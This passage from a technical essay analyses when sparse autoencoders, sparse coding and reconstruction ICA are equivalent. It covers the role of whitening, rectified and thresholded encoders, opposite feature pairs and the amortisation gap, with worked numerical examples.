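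Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, derive a formula of this kind for RICA in general, which shows that its features are always shorter than unit length. They also argue that the sparsity weight should be proportional to the standard deviation of the input, and note that Olshausen and Field set theirs to 0.14 times that value. Raw data has a different standard deviation in every direction, so a single sparsity weight can't suit them all.

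Fading features can help. Standard ICA with as many features as dimensions has to cover every direction with unit-length features, including directions that contain little but noise. RICA can shrink the features in those directions. This probably helps explain why, in Le and colleagues' experiments, RICA worked on raw image patches, whereas standard ICA learned noisy filters from them.

### Which link needs which conditions

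Le and colleagues connect RICA to sparse autoencoders, sparse coding and standard ICA, each under different conditions.

| RICA is equivalent to | provided that | Does the proof use white data? |
|---|---|---|
| a sparse autoencoder | weights are tied, activations are linear, there are no biases, and the penalty is $g$ applied to the code | no |
| sparse coding | the code is $Wx$ instead of the result of a search, and there is no bound on feature length | no |
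| standard ICA | there are no more features than dimensions, and $\lambda$ goes to infinity | yes |

The links to autoencoders and sparse coding follow directly by substitution. The bound on feature length can be dropped here because a code equal to $Wx$ cannot shrink while the features grow.

These substitutions are still drastic. Without its nonlinearity, an autoencoder has no mechanism for producing exact zeros, and sparse coding becomes a linear filter once the search is removed. So it is fair to say that Le and colleagues proved an equivalence between RICA and linear versions of the other two methods.

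The link to ICA takes both lemmas and a limit. For white data they turn the RICA objective into the sparsity term plus $\lambda\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2$, apart from a constant. Let $G$ be the sparsity term's value at the best orthonormal $W$, where the penalty vanishes. The minimiser of the whole objective can do no worse than $G$, and with a nonnegative $g$ such as the absolute value or $\log\cosh$, its penalty cannot exceed $G$ either. Hence

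$$\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2 \le \frac{G}{\lambda},$$

which goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows. In the limit, $W$ satisfies ICA's constraint exactly and minimises the same sparsity term. For any finite $\lambda$ the features stay slightly too short, as in the Laplace example.

When there are more features than dimensions, the rows of $W$ cannot all be orthonormal. Reconstruction can then enforce only $W^\top W = I$, and *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (Livezey, Bujan and Sommer, 2018) proves that this condition allows even exact duplicate features.

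Le and colleagues mention one more equivalence that does use whitening. A denoising autoencoder receives an input with added noise and has to reconstruct the clean version. Suppose the noise has mean zero and variance $\nu$ in every direction and is independent of the input. For a linear autoencoder with tied weights and white data, the average error is

$$\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2 + \nu\,\|W^\top W\|_F^2 = (1+\nu)\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2 + 2\nu\,\|W\|_F^2 - \nu n .$$

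The right-hand side is RICA's penalty, slightly enlarged, plus a constant and a multiple of the sum of squared weights. Adding noise to the input therefore has the same effect as adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

### Testing "only if"

Linear sparse autoencoders and sparse coding with the code $Wx$ have the same objective on any data, so Johnson and Corcoran's claim that the losses coincide "only if" the data are approximately white is wrong for these two methods. Whether the claim holds for RICA and ICA depends on $\lambda$ and the number of features.

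At a finite $\lambda$ the words are right. Start from a perfect reconstruction and shrink the squared weight along a single direction $u$ by an amount $t$, so that $M = -t\,uu^\top$. The orthonormality penalty is $t^2$ and the reconstruction error is $t^2\,u^\top S u$. They can agree for every direction only if $u^\top S u = 1$ for every unit vector $u$, which means $S = I$. If $\lambda$ may be rescaled, $S$ can be any multiple of the identity, but the variances still have to be equal. (Strictly, this holds for second moments about zero, which are variances when the mean is zero.)

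With as many features as dimensions, RICA converges to the constrained ICA objective as $\lambda \to \infty$ even without whitening, provided the data vary in every direction. The variances can be unequal. $S$ then has full rank, so $\operatorname{tr}(MSM)$ is a sum of squares with positive weights and vanishes only if $M = 0$, that is, if $W^\top W = I$. Since $W$ is square, $WW^\top = I$ as well, which is the ICA constraint.

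Convergence may be very slow. If $d_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, the argument that gave the bound $G/\lambda$ now gives $G/(\lambda d_{\min})$. For $S = \operatorname{diag}(4, 0.25)$, this bound is four times as large as it would be at $d_{\min} = 1$ with the same $G$, so a given level of orthonormality needs a $\lambda$ up to four times as large. If the weakest direction in the data has a millionth of the typical variance, no practical $\lambda$ would be large enough.

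With fewer features than dimensions, whitening is needed again. If the rows of $W$ are orthonormal, $W^\top W$ is a projection onto the space they span, and the reconstruction error is the variance outside that space:

$$\operatorname{tr}(MSM) = \operatorname{tr}(S) - \operatorname{tr}(WSW^\top).$$

On white data this error is always $n-k$, so the sparsity term alone determines which space $W$ spans. On raw data the error is smallest when $W$ spans the $k$ strongest principal directions, and a very large $\lambda$ forces $W$ into that space regardless of sparsity. Kanavati and colleagues recall this as an old result about linear autoencoders, whose solution spans the same space as principal component analysis, with an arbitrary rotation inside it. When $\lambda$ is that large, the sparsity term determines only the rotation.

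In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, a single feature on the strong axis leaves a reconstruction error of 0.25, and one on the weak axis leaves an error of 4. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the learned feature lies on the strong axis even if the data are Gaussian along that axis and very sparse along the weak one. Standard ICA has no reconstruction term, so it does not favor the axis that gives the lower error.

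The gradient of the reconstruction error shows the mechanism. It has two parts, one from the weights' role in the encoder and one from their role in the decoder:

$$\nabla_W \operatorname{tr}(MSM) = 2\,\underbrace{WMS}_{\text{encoder}} + 2\,\underbrace{WSM}_{\text{decoder}} .$$

When the rows of $W$ are orthonormal, $WM = 0$, so the encoder part of the gradient is zero on any data. The decoder part is also zero if the data are white ($S = I$). Otherwise it keeps turning the rows until they span a set of principal directions. On white data, the two parts are equal for any $W$ and sum to $4WM$, the gradient of the orthonormality penalty.

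### What the constraint loses on raw data

With a complete dictionary, infinite-weight RICA and the constrained ICA objective agree even on unwhitened data, but the constrained objective is not a sound way to do ICA on such data.

The reason lies in the determinant term of the ICA likelihood, $\log|\det W| + \sum_j \log p_j(W_jx)$. If the data really are a mixture $x = As$ of independent components with unit variance, the correct unmixing matrix makes the outputs uncorrelated with unit variance: $WCW^\top = I$. Taking determinants on both sides gives $|\det W|^2 \det C = 1$, and therefore

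$$\log|\det W| = -\tfrac12 \log\det C .$$

Every $W$ that satisfies $WCW^\top = I$ has the same determinant term, so one can drop it and maximise the rest. For white data, the condition becomes $WW^\top = I$ and the determinant term is zero. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) writes out both versions of the likelihood and points out that the simpler one adds a constraint to the optimisation. But as *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026) notes, an orthogonal $W$ has all its singular values equal to one, which keeps the problem well-conditioned.

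Requiring $W$ to be orthogonal restricts the solution even when the data are white. If real signals are not exact mixtures of independent components, the best unrestricted $W$ need not be orthogonal, so optimising with and without the constraint can give slightly different answers. *Accelerating likelihood optimization for ICA on real signals* (2018) starts from white data and still keeps the term $-\log|\det W|$ in its loss. It describes FastICA, a widely used algorithm, as an attempt to minimise this loss under the constraint $WW^\top = I$. *Faster ICA under orthogonal constraint* (2017) calls algorithms that whiten first and then look only for a rotation "orthogonal methods".

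On raw data the difference can be total. Return to the two pixels with variance 5 and covariance 3, and suppose they are mixtures of two independent Laplace sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ with unit variance:

$$x = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} s_1 \\ s_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each pixel is mostly one source with some of the other. The matrix that undoes this mixing is the ZCA matrix found earlier, with rows of about (0.53, −0.18) and (−0.18, 0.53). The cosine of the angle between these rows is −0.6, so they are far from perpendicular. The constraint $WW^\top = I$ therefore excludes this matrix, even if its rows are rescaled.

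With the absolute value as the penalty, the orthonormal $W$ with the lowest average penalty consists of the two principal directions, the sum and the difference of the pixels. Its average penalty is 3.18, compared with 3.25 for leaving the pixels as they are. The outputs are $2s_1 + 2s_2$ and $s_2 - s_1$, which each mix both sources equally, so the method has not separated them. After ZCA whitening, the coordinates are the sources. Leaving them as they are gives an average penalty of 1.41 and rotating them by 45 degrees gives 1.5, so the same objective now recovers the sources.

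The failure occurs because the sum of absolute values depends on variance as well as sparsity. An orthonormal $W$ leaves the total variance of the outputs unchanged, but the sum is lower when that variance is divided unevenly between them, and the principal directions divide it most unevenly. Even Gaussian data, which have no sparse structure, would give the same directions, with a sum of 3.39 along the principal axes and 3.57 along the pixel axes. Whitening removes this bias toward the principal directions by giving every output the same variance in every rotation.

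### Nonlinear autoencoders and the missing scale

Everything so far concerns linear codes. Researchers noticed in the 1990s that autoencoders with a nonlinearity also need white input if they are to find independent components. The method, called nonlinear PCA, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x - W^\top h(Wx)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $h$ is typically the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, applied to each output. On white data it gives results much like those of ICA. On raw data it tends to fail, and Kanavati and colleagues set out to explain why.

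If $W$ is square and orthogonal, the loss equals $\mathbb{E}\|y - h(y)\|_2^2$ with $y = Wx$. It measures only how much $\tanh$ distorts the outputs, which depends on their scale, because $\tanh(y)$ is almost equal to $y$ near zero and levels off at 1 for large inputs. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, a typical output in the strong direction is 2, which becomes 0.96, with a squared error of 1.07. A typical output in the weak direction is 0.5, which becomes 0.46, with a squared error of 0.0014. The strong direction therefore accounts for nearly the whole loss. In the weak direction the network is almost linear, so the error there does little to distinguish one rotation from another.

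Kanavati and colleagues conclude that the conventional loss lacks a scale factor. They add a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ containing the standard deviations of the outputs, which divides each output before the nonlinearity and multiplies it afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x - W^\top \Sigma\, h(\Sigma^{-1}Wx)\big\|_2^2 .$$

When the data are white and $W$ is orthogonal, $\Sigma$ is the identity and the loss reduces to the conventional one. If $h$ is linear, the two scale factors cancel, leaving the ordinary linear autoencoder. This explains why a linear autoencoder can perform PCA on raw data while a nonlinear one fails.

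The scale factor alone was not enough. When there are fewer features than dimensions, the decoder part of the gradient pulls $W$ towards the principal subspace. They argue that the decoder part then outweighs the encoder part, which contains the information about independence. They therefore train with the encoder part alone and reset each feature to unit length after every step.

They tested this on about 512,000 patches of 11 by 11 pixels from 500 small photographs, learning 32 filters without whitening. The new method produced separate vertical and horizontal line filters at different positions, whereas PCA had produced blurred combinations of them. The conventional loss produced no meaningful filters, and neither did the new loss with the decoder part put back. These results were judged by how the filters looked. The method also needed some tuning, since it worked with the nonlinearity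 $4\tanh(z/4)$, which saturates later, but not with plain $\tanh(z)$.

RICA has a milder version of the same problem. Its reconstruction is linear, but if $g$ is $\log\cosh$, the derivative of $g$ is $\tanh$, which has a fixed scale. For outputs much smaller than one, $\log\cosh(y)$ is close to $y^2/2$. The average of $y^2$ summed over a set of orthonormal features depends only on the space they span, so the penalty barely changes when features rotate among weak directions. Kanavati and colleagues describe RICA as nonlinear PCA that does not keep its features at unit length.

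Their own method works without whitening as a preprocessing step, but it still standardises every output inside the network. It is also restricted to orthogonal features, so it cannot undo a non-orthogonal mixture. When they mixed a sine wave, a square wave and a sawtooth with a non-orthogonal matrix, a single layer failed to separate them. FastICA, which whitens first, succeeded, and so did a network with two such layers. The first layer of that network whitens the data by finding a rotation and dividing each output by its standard deviation, and the second finds another rotation.

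## Coders that switch between linear and zero

The equivalence proof assumes linear codes, which almost never contain an exact zero. The encoders people use set most coefficients to zero with a nonlinearity. Johnson and Corcoran tried to extend the equivalence to some of these encoders. They began by observing that a rectified encoder is still linear for any one input, given which units are active.

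In these "switched linear" coders, each unit's output is a linear function of the input, possibly plus a constant, in one part of input space and exactly zero everywhere else. A sigmoid unit does not qualify because its output is curved and never reaches zero.

### The members of the class

The standard member is the tied-weight autoencoder with a rectifier, also known as a rectified linear unit (ReLU), as its activation function. Its code is $h = \max(0, Wx + b)$, with a separate bias for each unit. The soft threshold is the same encoder with one shared bias, $-\tau$:

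$$h_j = \max(0,\; W_jx - \tau).$$

The third member, the "triangle" code of Coates and colleagues, comes from K-means. This clustering algorithm summarises the data by $k$ centroids, each the mean of the inputs closest to it. The triangle code compares the distance to each centroid $c_j$ with the average distance $\mu(x)$ to all of them:

$$h_j = \max\big(0,\; \mu(x) - \|x - c_j\|_2\big).$$

About half the units are zero for a typical input. It is less clear that the other half are linear, since a distance is not a linear function of $x$. Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, worked out a variant with squared distances. The squared distance is $\|x\|^2 - 2c_j^\top x + \|c_j\|^2$, and the first term is the same for every centroid, so it cancels against the average. If all centroids have length one, the last term cancels too, which leaves

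$$h_j = 2\max\big(0,\; c_j^\top x - \tau(x)\big), \qquad \tau(x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k c_i^\top x .$$

This is twice a soft threshold function whose threshold depends on the input. One can go a step further than Denil, because the threshold is linear in $x$. It equals $\bar c^\top x$, where $\bar c$ is the average centroid, so the code is $2\max(0, (c_j - \bar c)^\top x)$, a ReLU encoder with centred features and no biases. Centroids of unequal length would only add a constant to each unit. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, likewise call the triangle code almost identical to a ReLU without bias, because the average projection tends to be close to zero.

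The original triangle code, which uses plain distances, fits the class only loosely. With centroids at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the unit at (1, 0) responds to the input (2, 0) with an output of 4 if distances are squared and 1.12 if they are plain. When the input doubles to (4, 0), the squared version's output doubles to 8, as a linear unit's should, while the plain version's drops to 1.06. Far from the centroids, the output of the plain version depends on the input's direction but hardly on its length.

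### One step of sparse coding

Denil's main result connects the soft threshold to sparse coding with non-negative coefficients. With the dictionary fixed, the best code minimises

$$\tfrac12\|W^\top h - x\|_2^2 + \tau\sum_j h_j \quad\text{subject to } h \ge 0 .$$

Proximal gradient descent solves this by alternating between a gradient step on the squared error and a second operation, which replaces each resulting number $a$ by the $u \ge 0$ that minimises $\tau u + \frac12(u-a)^2$, namely $\max(0, a-\tau)$. At $h = 0$, the gradient is $-Wx$, so a step of size one gives $Wx$, and the second operation turns this into $\max(0, Wx-\tau)$. The soft threshold is therefore the result of running the algorithm for one round from an all-zero code.

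The accuracy of this approximation depends on how much the features overlap. If the rows of $W$ are orthonormal, the squared error equals $\frac12\|h - Wx\|_2^2$ plus a constant, so each coefficient can be solved for separately and one step gives the exact code. (This case and the next example are not from Denil.) The earlier dictionary of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with the last scaled to length one, has overlapping features. With $\tau = 0.1$, the exact code for the image (1, 1) is (0, 0, 1.31), which reconstructs the image as (0.93, 0.93). One step gives the code (0.9, 0.9, 1.31) and the reconstruction (1.83, 1.83), because each coefficient is computed as though the other features were absent. Halving the step would bring the reconstruction down to (0.91, 0.91), but all three features would still be active.

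Denil tested how much the approximation matters on small photographs from two standard image collections. He encoded ZCA-whitened 6-by-6-pixel patches with 1,600 K-means features, running several sparse coding algorithms for 1 to 100 iterations. The one-step codes gave the worst reconstructions but the best features for classification. The comparison somewhat favours these codes because he had tuned $\tau$ for classification after a single step. Still, the result suggests that classification accuracy is a poor measure of how close a switched-linear code comes to the sparse coding optimum.

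### The argument from active sets

Johnson and Corcoran's own argument takes a different route. For an input $x$, let $\psi$ be its active set, the units for which $W_jx + b_j > 0$, and let $W_\psi$ contain only their rows. The inactive units contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the autoencoder's loss for this input is

$$\lambda\,\big\|W_\psi^\top (W_\psi x + b_\psi) - x\big\|_2^2 + \sum_{j\in\psi} (W_jx + b_j).$$

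Now set the biases to zero. Every active projection is positive, so $W_jx = |W_jx|$, and the loss becomes

$$\lambda\,\big\|W_\psi^\top W_\psi x - x\big\|_2^2 + \sum_{j\in\psi} |W_jx| .$$

For the active units, this is the RICA loss of Le and colleagues with the absolute value as the penalty. Since $k$ units have $2^k$ possible active sets, Johnson and Corcoran concluded that on whitened input the rectified autoencoder behaves like a "mixture of exponentially many ICA models". The units active for an input determine which model applies, and all the models take their features from the same dictionary.

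With up to $n$ linearly independent features in $n$ dimensions, every combination of active units occurs, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. With more features than dimensions, most combinations never occur. For example, 100 units without biases divide a plane into 200 regions along 100 lines through the origin, far fewer than $2^{100}$.

The word "ICA" is harder to defend. ICA finds its directions from the shape of the distribution, but within one region the sparsity term contains no information about shape. There $|W_jx|$ equals $W_jx$, so its average is $W_jm$, where $m$ is the region's mean input. The reconstruction error depends only on the region's second moments. Two data sets with the same share of inputs, mean and second moments in every region would therefore give the same loss and gradient, however much they differed otherwise. Non-Gaussian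 structure matters only because it affects how these numbers change when training moves the boundaries between regions. "A mixture of linear autoencoders with shared features" would be a safer description.

The theoretical paper *SplInterp* (2025) also treats an SAE as a patchwork of affine maps, one for each active set, but compares it with clustering and principal component analysis (PCA). It shows that for a given division of the inputs into regions, the most accurate patchwork subtracts each region's mean and runs a separate PCA within each region. An SAE generally can't do this because its regions have to share features.

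The other weak point is the step that sets the biases to zero. Konda and colleagues found that regularised autoencoders tend to learn large negative biases, because a unit needs one to stay inactive for most inputs. They showed that without biases, reconstruction pushes units that are active together towards orthogonality, and that a fixed non-zero bias removes this effect. The reconstruction is then off by $W_\psi^\top b_\psi$ even when the active features are orthonormal, so the features must change to correct the error. For a single unit with bias −0.5 and input 2, the weight that reconstructs the input exactly is 1.13 instead of 1.

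### Features in opposite pairs

Johnson and Corcoran trained rectified autoencoders on artificial data. With three units on a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the biases shifted the units to the edges of the cloud, where they formed a kind of bounding box, often roughly aligned with the principal axes. With six units, the features formed three pairs, each a vector and its negative. The pairs divided the space into octants, and exactly half of the units were active in each. On two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, even very large dictionaries tended to form pairs, especially with an L1 penalty.

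They saw pairs again on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In a dictionary with one and a half times as many features as pixels, many features were negatives of each other. They also trained a two-layer network with 64 units in the first layer and 1,024 in the second. The first layer seemed to follow the principal axes, and the second learned short segments of pen strokes.

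The paper notes explicitly that the digits were not whitened and that the network was trained without regularisation. This makes the pen strokes more impressive as a result about autoencoders, but it means the experiment cannot support the claim about whitening. The paper does not compare these results with results on whitened digits, and its only evidence for pairing is pictures, with no count of how many features had a partner.

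The pairs do matter for the equivalence, although Johnson and Corcoran do not draw the connection. Suppose the dictionary consists of the rows of $W$ and their negatives, and all biases are zero. For one pair, write $a = W_jx$. The two units output $\max(0,a)$ and $\max(0,-a)$, at most one of which is non-zero. Their joint contribution to the reconstruction is

$$W_j^\top\max(0,a) - W_j^\top\max(0,-a) = W_j^\top a ,$$

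and their joint contribution to the L1 penalty is $\max(0,a) + \max(0,-a) = |a|$. Adding up the pairs gives the reconstruction $W^\top Wx$ and the penalty $\sum_j |W_jx|$. The loss is therefore

$$\lambda\,\big\|W^\top Wx - x\big\|_2^2 + \sum_{j=1}^k |W_jx| ,$$

which is RICA's loss with $k$ features, computed by $2k$ rectified units. The identity is exact for every input and needs no whitening. If the data are also white, the two lemmas from the linear case apply to $W$, and the reconstruction error becomes the orthonormality penalty. A rectified autoencoder with $2n$ paired units in $n$ dimensions then corresponds to ordinary complete ICA, even though it looks twice overcomplete.

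The identity does not show that training will find pairs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses inputs that vary along a single line, with non-negative codes and a constant offset in the decoder. In this setting, one unit is best if the data are sparse, and two opposite units are best if the data are dense.

A simplified version of the calculation, for nearly perfect reconstruction, shows why. A single non-negative unit has to encode each input as its distance from one end of the line, so its average activity is the average of those distances. Two opposite units can encode distance from any point, and their average total activity is lowest when that point is the median. The single unit does equally well only if the median is at the end of the line, which requires at least half of the inputs to be exactly there. Gaussian data are far from meeting this condition,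 so one would expect the pairs found on Johnson and Corcoran's Gaussian data. Dorrell finds that the pairs disappear if units can take negative values.

SAEs trained on language models also contain opposite pairs, mainly among the units that are active most often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) scored each unit by multiplying the similarity of its encoder vector to another unit's by the similarity of their decoder vectors, so an exactly opposite pair scores one. Most units that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, in two types of SAE on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2. When the researchers removed the directions spanned by the frequently active units and trained a new SAE, far fewer such units appeared, so the pairs seem to reflect something in the activations. The paired identity doesn't apply to the many rarely active units without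 a partner.

A pair uses two units for one direction, which several researchers regard as wasteful. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE whose units can be positive or negative, and compared 16,384 of these with 32,768 non-negative units at six sites in two language models. With 64 units active on average, the share of variance explained differed by at most about 0.02 in either direction. This similarity could mean that the larger SAE consisted of pairs, but it could also arise because at least a third of that SAE's units were dead (never active) at every site, which made it much smaller than its nominal size. In a blinded audit, a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for the two sides of a signed unit.

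### Is whiteness needed only within a region?

Johnson and Corcoran add that the whitening requirement applies only to the region of data in which a given set of features is active, and that this might simplify the whitening transform. The first claim follows from applying their reduction and the first lemma to one region at a time. The region's average reconstruction error is $\operatorname{tr}(M_\psi S_\psi M_\psi)$, where $S_\psi$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs with active set $\psi$ and $M_\psi = W_\psi^\top W_\psi - I$, so the lemma requires only that $S_\psi = I$.

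But whitening the whole data set doesn't make the regions white. Take a white Gaussian in two dimensions, with features along the axes, and look at the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. Each coordinate still has an average square of 1. The two are independent, so their average product is the square of the average of one of them, $(\sqrt{2/\pi})^2 = 2/\pi \approx 0.64$. Hence

$$S_\psi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.64 \\ 0.64 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

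with eigenvalues of 1.64 along the diagonal and 0.36 across it. Within this quadrant, a departure from orthonormality along the diagonal costs 4.5 times as much as an equal one across it.

The problem arises with any data, not only Gaussian data. If two units without biases are both active throughout a region, their outputs are both positive there, so the average of $(W_ix)(W_jx)$ is positive. If $S_\psi$ were a multiple of the identity, this average would be the same multiple of $W_iW_j^\top$, so the two features would point less than 90 degrees apart and could not be perpendicular, as ICA requires. Regional whiteness and orthonormal features are therefore incompatible whenever two or more units are active together, and Johnson and Corcoran's condition can hold only in regions with a single active unit.

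Measuring the variances about the region's own mean looks more promising. The mean of the quadrant is (0.80, 0.80), and the covariance about it is 0.36 times the identity, which is white apart from a scale that $\lambda$ can absorb. The average reconstruction error in the quadrant, now with biases, splits into two parts:

$$0.36\,\|M_\psi\|_F^2 + \big\|M_\psi m + W_\psi^\top b_\psi\big\|_2^2 .$$

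If the biases cancel the second part, only the orthonormality penalty remains. But each unit has only one bias and is active in more than one region. With the two axes and their negatives as features, the unit for (1, 0) is active in both quadrants on the right. Suppose the features tilt slightly, so that $M_\psi$ has zeros on its diagonal and a small number $c$ elsewhere. To cancel the shift, this unit would need a bias of about $-0.8c$ in the upper right quadrant and about $+0.8c$ in the lower right quadrant, where the mean is (0.80, −0.80), so no single bias works in both.

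Whitening each region separately would not be simpler either, because the transform would depend on which units are active. That depends on the features, which change during training.

Opposite pairs avoid the difficulty. In every region, exactly one member of each pair is active, apart from inputs on the boundaries. Reversing the sign of a feature does not change the product $W_j^\top W_j$, so $W_\psi^\top W_\psi = W^\top W$ in all regions, and $M_\psi$ is the same matrix $M$ throughout. If $p_\psi$ is the share of inputs in region $\psi$, the total error is

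$$\sum_\psi p_\psi \operatorname{tr}(M S_\psi M) = \operatorname{tr}\Big(M \Big[\sum_\psi p_\psi S_\psi\Big] M\Big) = \operatorname{tr}(MSM).$$

Only the average of the regional matrices matters, which is the second-moment matrix of the whole data set. For the white Gaussian, the off-diagonal entries are 0.64 in two quadrants and −0.64 in the other two, so they cancel in the average. Global whiteness is then sufficient, even though no region is white.

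Without pairs, $M_\psi$ changes from region to region and the sum doesn't simplify. Two rectified units on the same white Gaussian show how far off the result can be. With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network loses the negative half of each coordinate, and the average squared error is 1. With the features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it reproduces the first coordinate perfectly and loses the second, and the error is again 1. The L1 penalties are also equal, so the autoencoder's loss is the same for both dictionaries, whereas the orthonormality penalty is 0 for the first and 2 for the second.

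### Thresholds and present-day activations

Most current SAEs belong to the switched-linear class, but few have the zero thresholds that the paired identity needs. JumpReLU leaves a projection unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps the $K$ largest projections for each input. It is linear wherever the same $K$ units are selected, although each unit's activity depends on the others. BatchTopK selects the largest projections across a whole batch of inputs, so during training the code for one input depends on the rest of the batch. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as state of the art. According to that paper, a trained BatchTopK SAE is converted into a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold, and this final form is switched linear.

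*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) extends Denil's one-step argument to these activations by changing the sparsity penalty. It also proposes the AbsTopK activation, which keeps the $K$ projections of largest magnitude, with their signs. A non-negative code would need two opposite features to represent a direction that can be positive or negative.

| Activation | Output for a projection $a$ | Sparse coding penalty behind the single step | Switched linear? |
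|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with threshold $\tau$ | $\max(0, a-\tau)$ | sum of coefficients, none negative | yes |
| JumpReLU | $a$ if $a > \theta$, otherwise 0 | number of non-zero coefficients, none negative | yes |
| TopK | $a$ if positive and among the $K$ largest, otherwise 0 | at most $K$ non-zero coefficients, none negative | yes, with regions that depend on all units |
| AbsTopK | $a$ if among the $K$ largest in magnitude, otherwise 0 | at most $K$ non-zero coefficients | yes, with signed outputs |

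Konda and colleagues had used the JumpReLU formula in 2014, with the threshold fixed at 1 in most experiments. They wanted a unit to output zero for weak inputs without subtracting anything from strong ones. A calculation for white Gaussian data, with opposite pairs of orthonormal features and a threshold of 1, illustrates the benefit. Both the soft threshold and JumpReLU set 68% of the signed coefficients to zero, but JumpReLU loses 20% of the variance and the soft threshold loses 52%, because it also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

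Both coders have some reconstruction loss where the linear code would have none, so a positive threshold breaks the identity with RICA even when all features come in pairs. If the coordinates follow a Laplace distribution of the same variance instead of a Gaussian, the losses fall to 41% and 17%. Thresholds therefore make the reconstruction error lower for sparse directions, whereas with a linear code only the sparsity term would depend on how white data is rotated. This may partly explain why Konda and colleagues could learn useful features with no sparsity penalty.

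Whitening may also help coders with thresholds for a reason unrelated to ICA, by evening out how often their units are active. Suppose that unit-length features share a threshold of 1 and the data are Gaussian, with variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along the other. A unit on the high-variance axis is active for 31% of inputs, and one on the low-variance axis for 2%. After whitening, both are active for 16%. TopK has a similar bias on raw data, since the largest projections tend to come from the directions with the most variance. An autoencoder that learns a separate bias or threshold for each unit can partly correct for this, but a soft threshold with one shared constant cannot. This would help explain why Coates and colleagues found that whitening improved the simplest coders.

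## Where the equivalence stops: optimised codes, extra features and correlated causes

To connect sparse coding with RICA, Le and colleagues replaced the search for the best code with the product $Wx$. This is almost harmless for a dictionary with orthonormal rows, where, as the previous section noted, a single thresholding step gives the exact code. With the absolute value as penalty and coefficients of either sign, that code is a soft threshold that keeps the sign:

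$$h_j = \operatorname{sign}(W_jx)\,\max\big(0,\ |W_jx| - \tau\big), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{2\lambda}.$$

If we put this code back into the sparse coding objective, divided by $2\lambda$, each coefficient contributes $a^2/2$ if $|a| \le \tau$ and $\tau|a| - \tau^2/2$ otherwise, where $a = W_jx$. This is the Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out, like $\log\cosh$. The only other term is $\tfrac12(\|x\|_2^2 - \|Wx\|_2^2)$, which vanishes when there are as many features as dimensions. This leaves the sum of Huber penalties on the projections, with orthonormal $W$, which is the ICA objective. Sparse coding restricted to a complete orthonormal dictionary is thus a form of ICA on any data, even if it still searches for the best code for each input.

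Ordinary sparse coding has no such restriction, but whitening makes the true features of a complete mixture of uncorrelated sources orthonormal. In the two-pixel mixture, the features have a cosine of 0.6 on raw data and 0 after whitening, so a soft threshold then gives the exact sparse code for the true dictionary.

### Features that compete to explain an input

When features overlap, their coefficients depend on each other. For features of length one, the best code satisfies

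$$h_j = S_\tau\Big(W_jx - \sum_{i\neq j} (W_jW_i^\top)\,h_i\Big),$$

where $S_\tau$ is the soft threshold above. The sum is the part of feature $j$'s projection for which the other active features already account.

The features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) also have a cosine of 0.6. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.36, 0.48) have the same projection on the second feature, 0.6. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best code for the first input, which equals the first feature, is (0.9, 0). The best code for the second input, which is 0.6 times the second feature, is (0, 0.5). No function of the projection on the second feature alone can produce the second entry of both codes, because that entry is 0 for one input and 0.5 for the other.

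Separate encoder weights only partly solve this. A unit with weights (0, 1.25), perpendicular to the first feature, gives 0 and 0.6 for the two inputs, close to the right answers. These weights are correct when both features are active. But when only the second feature is active, its best coefficient is $W_2x - \tau$, which grows along (0.6, 0.8). A unit that applies a fixed function to one projection can respond to changes in only one direction, so it can't be right in both cases.

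Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a probabilistic version of this. In their model, each feature is either on or off, and the input contains Gaussian noise. If a feature is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature, no function of a single projection equals the probability that the feature is on. They illustrate the problem with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. A wet roof is evidence for rain, so it makes the sprinkler less likely, although the roof has no direct connection with the sprinkler. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The theorem covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, where a unit's activity depends on all the other projections.

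### The amortisation gap

With more features than dimensions, one-pass encoders can fail even without noise. Consider three unit-length features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with non-negative coefficients. If only one feature is active, rectified projections recover the code exactly, because the projections onto the other two are negative and rectification sets them to zero. If the first two features are both active with coefficient 1, each halves the other's projection, and the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

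Different weights or biases would not help. The first unit has to output 1 both when its feature is active alone and when the second feature is also active, so its weights must be perpendicular to the second feature and, by the same reasoning, to the third. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a unit with zero weights gives the same output for every input.

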